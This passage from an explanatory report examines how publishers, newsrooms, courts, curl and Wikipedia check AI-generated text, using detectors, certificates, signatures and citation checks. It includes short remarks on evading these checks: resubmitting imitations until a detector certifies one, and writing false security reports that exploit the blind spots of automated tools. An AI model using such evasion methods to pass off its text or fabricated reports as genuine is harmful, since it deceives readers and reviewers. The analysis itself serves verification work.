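Hachette Book Group had gone further a year before the scandal. Its *Author AI FAQ* (2025) asks authors to summarise any use of AI in creating the text when they submit it, and says that new contracts will require this. Authors don't have to disclose using AI for brainstorming, research or spelling. The FAQ also says that Hachette itself might use AI to spot AI-generated submissions.

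The cancellation seems to have changed little in how Hachette checks manuscripts. Its chief executive said in June that the company had no systematic way of checking for AI authorship (Hershberger 2026, *US Book Show Sessions on AI, Growth*). He called the detectors imperfect, said that authors worry about having their work fed into them, and didn't want a culture of suspicion. Penguin Random House told Publishers Weekly that its contracts require original work and that it has trained editors to discuss AI with authors. None of the other big publishers replied. The Authors Guild proposed a contract clause that would stop publishers from uploading an author's work to a language model for summaries, among other uses (Friedman, *AI and Publishing*).

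Publishers can afford to check manuscripts. Scanning a 90,000-word novel with Pangram would cost $45 at its standard price. If Pangram's false positive rate of at most about 0.03% holds for novels, a publisher scanning 1,000 human-written manuscripts a year would wrongly flag at most about one every three years. But the choice of detector matters a great deal. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* tested five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram rated every article 0% AI and Originality.ai rated none above 1%, while Sidekicker.ai rated all ten at least 71% AI.

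It is less clear what a publisher can do once a manuscript is flagged. Friedman, who reports on the book trade, writes that a publisher can't end a contract just because its software flagged the text, since detectors aren't considered legally reliable. The publisher has a stronger case if it rejects the manuscript as poor work, or if it finds hard evidence such as a prompt the author forgot to delete. In a lawsuit it might also obtain the author's chat records. The Guild goes further and says that cancelling a book on a detector's result alone would breach the contract, but the Guild is an interested party and a court may disagree.

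Friedman adds that some publishers use a detector only to open a conversation with the author, because a third party's figure feels less like a personal accusation. The best time for Hachette to have that conversation was the summer of 2025, before it bought the book, when Ballard could have shown her drafts and named her editor in private. By March the New York Times had reported the flag, and McIlroy, who had brought the story to the newspaper, thought that Hachette "threw Ballard under the bus".

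Two months later, the organisers of a short-story prize made the opposite choice on similar evidence. Readers noticed that Pangram rated "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, one of the winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, 100% AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, stood by it and noted that detectors are imperfect.

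In non-fiction, the problem is inaccurate content, which an origin check wouldn't solve. The New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and called them accidental. Friedman says publishers don't fact-check books and rely on authors to get things right. A content check would have been straightforward, since anyone can look up a quotation or ask the person who supposedly said it. Checking 100 quotations at ten minutes each would cost about $670 at our magazine editor's hourly rate.

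### Certificates of human authorship

An author can also make the promise to readers directly. In January 2025 the Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark that its members can print on their books, and in March 2026 it opened the scheme to anyone whose book is published in the United States. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by then. The Society of Authors runs a British version, which Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* describes.

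The author signs a licence agreement declaring that a person wrote the text, and nobody examines the manuscript. The Guild allows minimal exceptions, such as spelling and grammar tools, and permits research with AI. Non-members pay $10 a title and have to verify their identity. Readers can search a public database to see whether a book is registered, which exposes marks copied onto the covers of unregistered books, but an entry shows only that the author signed the agreement.

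An author who makes a false declaration breaches the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and makes a "fraudulent representation", and may also be liable for consumer fraud. Bartz's *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* quotes the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, who doubts that many people who knowingly used AI would sign an agreement that states their liability in bold type. She is probably right, but a writer who wants to pass off a chatbot's novel can leave the mark off, and at present nobody will ask why it is missing.

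The declaration is riskier for writers in Ballard's position. If her account is true, she could have signed in good faith and still made a false statement, because the licence covers the whole text, including her editor's changes. An author who signs should get the same promise in writing from everyone who works on the manuscript.

Rasenberger told Bartz that the Guild was looking into spot checks with a good detector and an appeals process. A rival service, Verify My Writing, already tests texts with Pangram's technology before certifying them. It correctly identified both of Bartz's samples, one she wrote herself and one ChatGPT wrote in her style. But Ron Charles, who writes a newsletter, had ChatGPT turn an interview transcript into a 500-word article in his voice, and the service certified it as "100% Human Based". The process took him 90 seconds and cost $10.

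One such failure is unsurprising because detectors often miss text in which a model imitates a particular author. A certificate makes these misses more serious because the cheat chooses what to submit. If each imitation has a 10% chance of passing, as in Epoch AI's test, and the results are independent, someone who submits ten versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one certificate, for at most $100. A service could limit this by identifying its customers and counting their failed submissions.

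### Text that newsrooms receive

Newsrooms also rely on declarations. The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that their article was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". According to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Pangram flagged 17 of the paper's guest articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. One contributor said he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check his grammar, and that the Post's editors had then edited the piece several times. Taken literally, the declaration would forbid even a spelling checker, so it is easy to break and hard to enforce.

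The Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that University of Maryland researchers ran Pangram on 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9% of them. If Pangram's false positive rate is 0.03%, only about 56 of the nearly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes, so the overall figure is believable.

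Verdicts on single articles are less reliable. Bartz quotes a Wall Street Journal writer who ran three of the flagged opinion pieces through Pangram again. Compared with the researchers' database, one changed from mixed to fully human, another from mixed to fully AI, and a third from AI to mixed. Max Spero, Pangram's co-founder, replied that the company had since made its software more cautious, and that rerunning the whole collection gave similar results. Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in a total, so a newspaper accusing one writer can't rely on the overall results being stable.

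The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sells newsrooms a verification dashboard called AP Verify, which launched just before Christmas 2025. It combines reverse image search, frame-by-frame video analysis, shadow detection, geolocation and translation, and uses the detector GPTZero to check text. It also records what the journalist checked, so that an editor can later see how the newsroom reached a decision. About a dozen newsrooms had tried it for a month each when GPTZero published an account of it. Aimee Rinehart, a former AP product manager, calls GPTZero "the best of the ones that we reviewed". The account comes from the detector's seller, gives no error rates and mentions no story that the text check stopped.

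AP Verify's tools for pictures do much more to help journalists check content than its text tool, GPTZero. A journalist with a video of a flood can compare the buildings with a map and look for footage from another angle. If a stranger emails a written account of the same flood, GPTZero only estimates whether a model wrote it. Calling the sender to ask what she could see from where she stood is a more useful check.

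Journalists and researchers discussed this kind of problem in June 2026 at a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran with New York University's journalism school. In the resulting *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), CITP advises newsrooms not to use tools as definitive judges of "real" or "fake". Each tool should contribute some evidence at one stage of verification, and the combined evidence should raise or lower a journalist's confidence. CITP lists tools for images, audio, video and documents, but warns that it hasn't tested all of them.

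A detector's flag deserves only some weight, as the odds calculation at the beginning of this report shows. Suppose a reporter receives a leaked company memo and thinks it as likely to be forged as genuine. Forgers use AI for 80% of such memos, and company staff use it for 40% of real ones. A correct finding that AI wrote the memo doubles the odds of forgery to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. She then asks the company, which denies 95% of forgeries and 10% of genuine memos. A denial multiplies the odds by 9.5, to 19 to 1, or 95%. She learns much more from the company's answer than from even a perfect detector, because honest people use AI too.

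CITP also distinguishes between authentication, which establishes where an item came from, and verification, which tests whether it shows what it is supposed to show. An authentic photograph with an accurate time and place may still not support the claim in its caption. The same distinction applies to signed text.

### Signing an article

A publisher can protect its own articles against forgery by signing them. Suppose the health magazine publishes its article on the stroke drug as a PDF with signed metadata. Under the C2PA standard this works roughly as follows:

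1. The magazine's software computes a hash of the file's contents, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter.
2. It writes a record, which C2PA calls a manifest, containing the hash and statements about the article, such as the date and whether an AI model generated the text.
3. It signs the record with the magazine's private key and adds a certificate. In the certificate an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the magazine.
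4. It stores the signed record inside the PDF.
5. A reader's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

If a forger changes "halves the risk" to "doubles the risk", the hashes no longer match. He can write a new record, but without the magazine's private key he can't sign it in the magazine's name.

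Copying the words out of the PDF usually loses the record. Recent versions of the C2PA specification provide a way to keep it in plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol, such as a black or a coloured heart. Because a byte has 256 possible values, software can match each value to one selector and write the whole signed record as an invisible string in the article.

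This works when someone copies the whole article into a program that keeps the invisible characters, but many programs strip them, and anyone can delete them deliberately. The hash covers the entire text, so a reader can't use it to check a single paragraph. A 5-kilobyte record would double the length of an 800-word article, which has about 5,000 characters, and wouldn't fit in a short post on a site with a character limit. C2PA also lets a publisher keep the record online and use a watermark or a fingerprint of the text to find it again. For a news article, it is simpler to look for the quoted paragraph on the newspaper's website.

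A valid signature ties the article to the magazine, but the software checks only the hash and the key, so an article containing an invented trial or a false statement about AI also passes. Signing makes a responsibility rule easier to enforce, because the magazine can't plausibly deny publishing the article unless somebody stole its key.

### How labels change what readers believe

Publishers who use AI also have to decide what to tell readers, at least where the EU's labelling duty applies and no editor has reviewed the text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written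 it.

The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". The second experiment found that readers distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had written them entirely, with no human supervision. That assumption fits the EU's compulsory label, but it is wrong when a newspaper voluntarily labels an article that its editors have checked.

Labels don't always have this effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI model had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift or to how accurate people found the message,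 although almost everyone who saw a label believed it. This may be because readers can judge a full argument on its merits but have little besides the source to go on when they read a headline.

Toff and Simon's *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* found that readers trusted news articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, presumably the readers a newspaper least wants to lose. This loss largely disappeared when the article listed the sources used to produce it. Readers can also use the list to check the article, if the sources exist.

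## Courts and invented citations

A judge can check a legal brief more easily than a reporter can check a leaked memo, because the brief relies mostly on earlier court decisions, which anyone can look up by name and number. English and American judges follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer who argues that the law favours her client has to cite cases that support her. Language models write such citations fluently whether or not the cases exist. Courts have responded by penalising whoever signs a filing with false citations, usually without needing to know whether AI wrote it.

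### Mata and Ayinde

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in the Southern District of New York, was the first well-known case of AI-invented citations. Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find several of the decisions it cited. When the judge ordered copies, Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after others questioned them.

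The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A homeless man had challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed his case, and his barrister, who was still in training, cited five decisions that don't exist. The council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find them and, two weeks later, after searching again with a barrister's help, that they were fake. In the reply she drafted, the trainee called the problem "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

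The barrister denied using AI. The judge said he couldn't determine whether she had, and penalised her anyway. The High Court later saw two possible explanations: either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. Both would be contempt of court. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and perhaps poorly supervised, but referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

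The same judgment deals with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations in the claimant's papers and found that 18 of the cases didn't exist, including one under the name of the judge handling the application. Many of the others didn't contain what the papers attributed to them. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

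A lawyer accused of inventing a case can clear herself by producing a copy from a proper legal database. The source matters because the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted copies of opinions that ChatGPT had invented. A student whose essay scores 84% on an AI detector has no equivalent way to clear herself.

### Signing, not drafting

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out the reasoning at length in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum appeal. The opening brief cited two cases that don't exist and put invented quotations into two real ones. The government's lawyers didn't point this out, and both sides asked the court to decide without a hearing. The court refused, and one of the asylum seekers' two lawyers then noticed the fake cases while preparing for the hearing.

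His colleague filed a correction that called the invented citations typographical errors and substituted real cases with similar names, but those cases didn't support the argument either. At the hearing, the first lawyer denied several times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Law graduates without a licence had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, though their clients won the appeal. The court would have considered a lighter penalty if the lawyers had owned up in the correction.

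In the Ninth Circuit's view, a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whether the errors came from AI or a person. Using AI to draft the brief is not itself a violation. But the court also expects a lawyer who finds an error to disclose its source, so judges may have to decide whether a lawyer who denies using AI is telling the truth.

Finding out where false quotations or citations came from can take a court a lot of work. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a lawyer told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that her false quotations came from summaries on free legal websites. The judges read the summaries of the cases she had cited, found none of the quotations and concluded that AI had written most or all of her brief. They ordered her to pay $2,500. Nebraska's Supreme Court avoided this work in a December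 2026 case, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). A lawyer admitted that two of her citations were fictitious, couldn't explain them and denied using AI. The court struck them out and referred her for discipline without deciding where they had come from.

A precedent is equally good whoever found it, but origin matters much more when the text is evidence, because a witness statement has value as the witness's own account. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement. Appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a statement in this way. Checking the statement's facts would not have revealed how it was prepared.

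### Should filers certify their use of AI?

Some American judges also want a certificate about AI with each filing. The Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare the document or that a person had checked the AI text for accuracy. In many of the 13 public comments, critics called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already have a duty to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the rule and posted a reminder on its website.

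The best argument for certificates is that other warnings haven't worked. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might have to make lawyers certify that they understand how fallible AI tools are and have taught their staff about this. A certificate puts the warning in front of the person signing it. If courts also required one from people without a lawyer, it would reach some who have never heard of the professional rules. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would sign and still file invented cases.

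The Fifth Circuit's draft required a human check only from people who said they had used AI, so it could have missed a case like *LNU*. The law firm had banned AI, and its two lawyers said this was why they hadn't suspected it. They could have certified in good faith that nobody had used it. Search engines add to the problem. The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* later said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were.

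The signer of a certificate about the citations themselves needs to know only whether somebody has looked up the cases, not how a colleague wrote the draft. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

### One citation, three checks

The trainee barrister's first invented case was *R (on the application of El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which she cited as a High Court ruling on temporary housing.

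Software is well suited to checking whether a cited case exists, but it needs to compare the case's name with its number. The number given for the invented case *El Gendi* belongs to a real decision about whether a charity owes business rates, so a program that tested only whether the number was valid would pass the citation. The program also needs to search an official source, such as the free National Archives database, because a general web search for *El Gendi* now finds the judgment that exposed the fake and news stories about it. Some real decisions are missing from free databases, so a failed search is a reason to ask for a copy before accusing anyone.

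Software can check a lawyer's quotations by searching the text of the cited decision. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations, 15 of them attributed to real decisions. Checking only whether the cases existed would have missed those 15. A text search would have caught them, though it would also flag some quotations that a lawyer had legitimately shortened.

Paraphrases are harder to check. In *LNU*, one of the substitute cases was *Udo v. Garland*, which the lawyers cited to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum claim. The court mentions such reports once in *Udo*, to say that those in an earlier case proved little. A keyword search would find the phrase, but someone would have to read the passage to see that it doesn't support the lawyers' point. A good current model would probably notice the mismatch too if it had the full text, but a lawyer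 who relied on its answer would need to check that as well.

Facts need to be checked as well as citations. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT made up police testimony in that appeal. A reader could discover this only by checking the trial record.

A cited decision may no longer be good law because a later court has overruled it or the legislature has changed the statute behind it. Legal publishers sell citators, databases that list later decisions citing a case and mark those that criticize it. Software can assemble this list, but a reader has to work out whether the later court rejected the point the lawyer needs or a different one.

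The *El Gendi* passage would have been wrong even if the case had been real. The brief said that the Housing Act requires a council to house people during a review, but the Act says that it "may" do so, which anyone could have checked by reading one sentence of the statute.

### How reliable are legal research tools?

Specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that UNC Law Library quotes. These tools look up documents before they answer, which should make them safer than a plain chatbot. At the 17% rate, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one false or unsupported answer, if the errors are independent.

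The article tested the products alongside GPT-4, which is several generations old, so current versions probably do better. But the Ninth Circuit says that newer models mainly invent fewer cases, and still often cite real cases that don't support the claim. The court thinks these errors may do more harm in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. If so, better tools are removing the errors that software can catch and leaving those that a person has to find by reading the case. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that in April another appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

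### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these cases. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 entries from around the world, up from 1,455 on 17 May, or about five more a day. Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people without a lawyer and 587 that involved lawyers.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case when a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions. So a false citation appears only if somebody notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision.

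The count therefore doesn't measure how often filings contain invented cases. If 1,000 filings contained an invented case in each of two years, and courts caught 10% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, the count would rise from 100 to 300 although the number of such filings hadn't changed. Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Greater use of AI, better detection or both could explain the rise. The 885 entries also don't show that people without lawyers make more mistakes, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made. NPR (2025) quoted Charlotin as suspecting that there were many more cases than he had found.

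Some entries in the database may not belong there. It lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American lawyer cases. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed the Nebraska case as an AI incident even though the court never established that AI was involved.

Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases and a sum of money in 158, so not every entry is a penalty. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

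### Why invented citations keep appearing

Willison (2025) recalled expecting the publicity around *Mata* to keep lawyers from making the same mistake. Checking that 20 cases exist takes perhaps 20 minutes, or $100 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, the check would be worth doing whenever the chance of a fine exceeded one in 30. Reading all 20 cases at 20 minutes each would cost $2,000, so the chance would have to exceed two in three. A suspension or a ruined reputation is far worse than a fine, but this difference in cost may explain why a busy lawyer might skip the reading.

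Some lawyers skip the quick check that would expose an invented citation because they leave it to somebody else. The solicitor in the bank case relied on his client, and the lawyers in *LNU* relied on graduates whom they had told to check their own citations. The law centre in *Ayinde* relied on its barrister, who had signed the document herself. Others may not have known that they were using AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes an English prosecutor who relied on an invented decision when she chose to continue a case against a child. The Guardian understands that the invented decision came from an AI answer to an internet search. The child's lawyers found it only after prosecutors disclosed her written reasons, more than five months later. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't affected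 the outcome.

Workload probably matters too. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She didn't compare this with such firms' share of all court filings, so the figure may partly reflect how common they are.

Opposing lawyers are supposed to catch invented citations that the lawyer signing a filing misses, but they don't always check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed invented citations. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district for two years. Opponents who do check must pay for the search up front and may struggle to recover the money. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his AI use, noting that he had given them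 the "runaround", according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The threat of professional discipline doesn't deter people who represent themselves, the largest group in the American entries. The High Court's judgment describes the case of a Mrs Harber, who cited nine invented decisions, supplied by a friend, in her appeal against a tax penalty. She didn't see why it mattered, since she thought there must be other decisions like them, and asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She hadn't heard of the free websites where she could have checked the cases.

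Courts could check for themselves that citations exist when a document arrives, as ICLR did with the references in its submissions. This would cover everyone who files, with or without a lawyer, but courts would need staff to review whatever the software flags.

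## curl and Wikipedia: open projects that take text from strangers

Unlike courts, open projects on the internet often don't know the names of the people who send them text. curl, a program that transfers data over networks, accepts reports of security flaws from anyone who opens an account, and Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit its articles. For years, both relied on the fact that a convincing contribution took some effort to write. Chatbots removed most of that effort, and the people who check contributions had to deal with the resulting text.

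### False reports at curl

curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, with perhaps thirty billion installations. A security team of seven, including curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, judges the reports. From 2019 the project rewarded real finds through HackerOne, a platform that collects such reports. Researchers earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, about $1,150 each. The table combines figures from Stenberg's weekly email of 28 November 2025 with those in Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

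| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | almost 13% |
| January to late November 2025 | 140 | under 6% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The shares work out to about 11 real vulnerabilities in 2024 and 8 in 2025, a small change compared with the rise in other reports from about 75 to 132. The team classed 28 of the 2025 reports as "AI slop", meaning plausible but worthless AI text, up from 6 the year before. That count is conservative, and Stenberg suspects that AI misled many of the other reporters too.

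Each report takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*), or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At the 2025 share of reports that were real vulnerabilities, the team would have spent roughly 26 to 210 person-hours for each real one. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried a simple origin check. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he required people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

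curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Reports dried up for a few weeks and then came back at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. By April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use.

The end of the bounty may not fully explain the change, though it gave people less reason to send guesses. AI tools for finding flaws improved at about the same time, and maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Money can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for vulnerabilities, and HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in their reports.

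### Running the fault

In September 2026 Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported the most serious curl flaw in years, which she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code. curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. A malicious server could put its own data there during an upload and, under rare conditions, make the user's computer run the attacker's code. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours because the report included everything needed to reproduce it.

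A reproducer is a script or small program that makes the fault happen. Checking a report with one works roughly like this:

1. The maintainer sets up the affected version of curl on an isolated machine, since a stranger's program may itself be harmful.
2. He runs the reproducer and watches whether curl crashes, leaks data or does something else it shouldn't.
3. If the fault appears, he works out who could trigger it and how much damage it would do.
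4. He changes the code and runs the reproducer again. If the fault has gone, the reproducer becomes a permanent test.

In the second step, nobody has to trust the reporter or know whether a person or a model found the fault. Stenberg writes that the team cares whether a problem is real and how serious it is, and that how somebody found it rarely matters.

The third step still needs judgement. In November 2026, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the scanner wrongly labelled 36 of them as vulnerabilities. A failed reproduction isn't conclusive either, since a fault may appear only on one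 operating system or with unusual settings.

### The argument for checking correctness

In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey published in August 2026, Ding, Dong and colleagues generalise from cases like curl's. They argue that the origin of a report is the wrong thing to check, because a tired human analyst can write a report as empty as an AI's, and an AI-assisted analysis is useful if it survives verification.

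Style detectors should do especially badly on security reports, partly because people write them from rigid templates, with standard headings and pasted error logs. Some detectors associate such predictable text with machines. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens. Signatures don't solve the problem, because a researcher can sign a report of a fault that doesn't exist.

Instead, Ding and colleagues would treat each report as a hypothesis and test it with software before a person sees it. One program would search the code for the path the report describes. Another would run the compiled program on many inputs, and a third would work out mathematically whether the claimed conditions can occur together. Every tool has blind spots. The third, for example, becomes impractical for complex programs because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. A false report would have to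 get past at least two of the tools, but an attacker who knew their blind spots could write one that does.

They also propose a score for how well a report supports its claim. A claim of memory corruption might depend on four conditions:

- an outsider can supply the data
- the data reaches the dangerous operation unfiltered
- the operation can happen in realistic use
- the memory area is too small for the data

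A report scores 0.75 if it offers concrete evidence for three of the four items. But the score only measures whether evidence is present, and a model can invent a convincing execution trace.

Parts of the survey are already dated. It says that watermarking can break generated code, but this is truer of older schemes that shift a model's word choices than of newer ones, for which Nemecek and colleagues found little or no loss. It covers curl only to January 2026 and treats false reports as a systematic product of how language models work, which is hard to reconcile with the reports curl has received since March. The survey's central argument still holds, and these better reports strengthen it, because a rule against AI would now exclude most of the useful findings curl receives.

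### Wikipedia's rule about sources

An encyclopedia article can't be tested by running it, as code can, so Wikipedia has long relied on verifiability, the rule that a reader must be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026), from a firm that advises people on Wikipedia drafts, stresses that the rule doesn't test whether a claim is true. A doctor can't add that she has seen the stroke drug work, but a schoolboy can add the result of a published trial if he cites it.

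Trust therefore rests on the source instead of the contributor, which is about as close to zero trust as an open encyclopedia can get. But editors also took shortcuts. Sage Ross of Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, said that editors used to judge newcomers by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Chatbots have made those signals useless. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross finds that current models often get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source.

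*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real German and French publications, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

Wikipedia's sources can be AI-generated too. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contains over 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A reader who checks such a reference may find that it matches the article. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announced that Wikimédia France is working with Next on a moderation tool against these sites. Checking whether text is AI-generated makes more sense for a whole website than for one article, because there is far more text to judge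 and the site has no reputation to lose.

### Quick deletion and the signs of AI

English Wikipedia editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some AI-generated pages immediately. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the stated reason was that editors need a way to delete bogus content as quickly as people can produce it.

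The criterion covers pages that nobody reviewed before posting. The evidence is a chatbot's remark to its user left in the text, references that don't exist, or citations unrelated to the subject. A careful reviewer would have removed these, so they show carelessness as well as AI use.

Software can find some invented references. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the other twelve, so software can check whether it is correct. An invented number passes this test only one time in ten, and four invented numbers all pass one time in 10,000. The test can't catch a real ISBN attached to the wrong book. People also make typing errors, so one bad number proves little.

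Style is weaker evidence. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists chatbot habits, but warns that chatbots learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's own editors. Editors look for several signs together, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, and then check the citations and the contributor's other recent edits. 林 reports that even a very high detector score isn't valid grounds for quick deletion.

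### The 2026 ban on AI-written articles

On 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia went further and prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text. The vote was 44 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, explains that the previous guideline had only forbidden generating new articles from scratch. There are two exceptions:

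- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, if the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under a separate guideline.

The translation exception is risky. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how contractors for an organisation called OKA translated articles by pasting them into chatbots. OKA told them not to change content without checking it, but errors still got in.

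The ban seems to be the opposite of what Ding and colleagues recommend, since an editor who generates a paragraph and carefully checks every citation still breaks the rule. But Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models justifies the ban on the grounds that AI text often violates the site's content policies. It also says that signs of style alone can't justify sanctions, and recommends looking at whether the text complies with those policies. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. The ban is best understood as a way to enforce that contract when volunteers can't check everything.

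### How much AI text there is, and who gets blamed

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff published the first measurement in 2024, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They set two detectors to a false positive rate of 1% on older articles, and these flagged over 5% of new English ones. Of 1,000 new articles, more than 50 would be flagged, roughly 10 of them wrongly, which leaves at least 4% with AI text.

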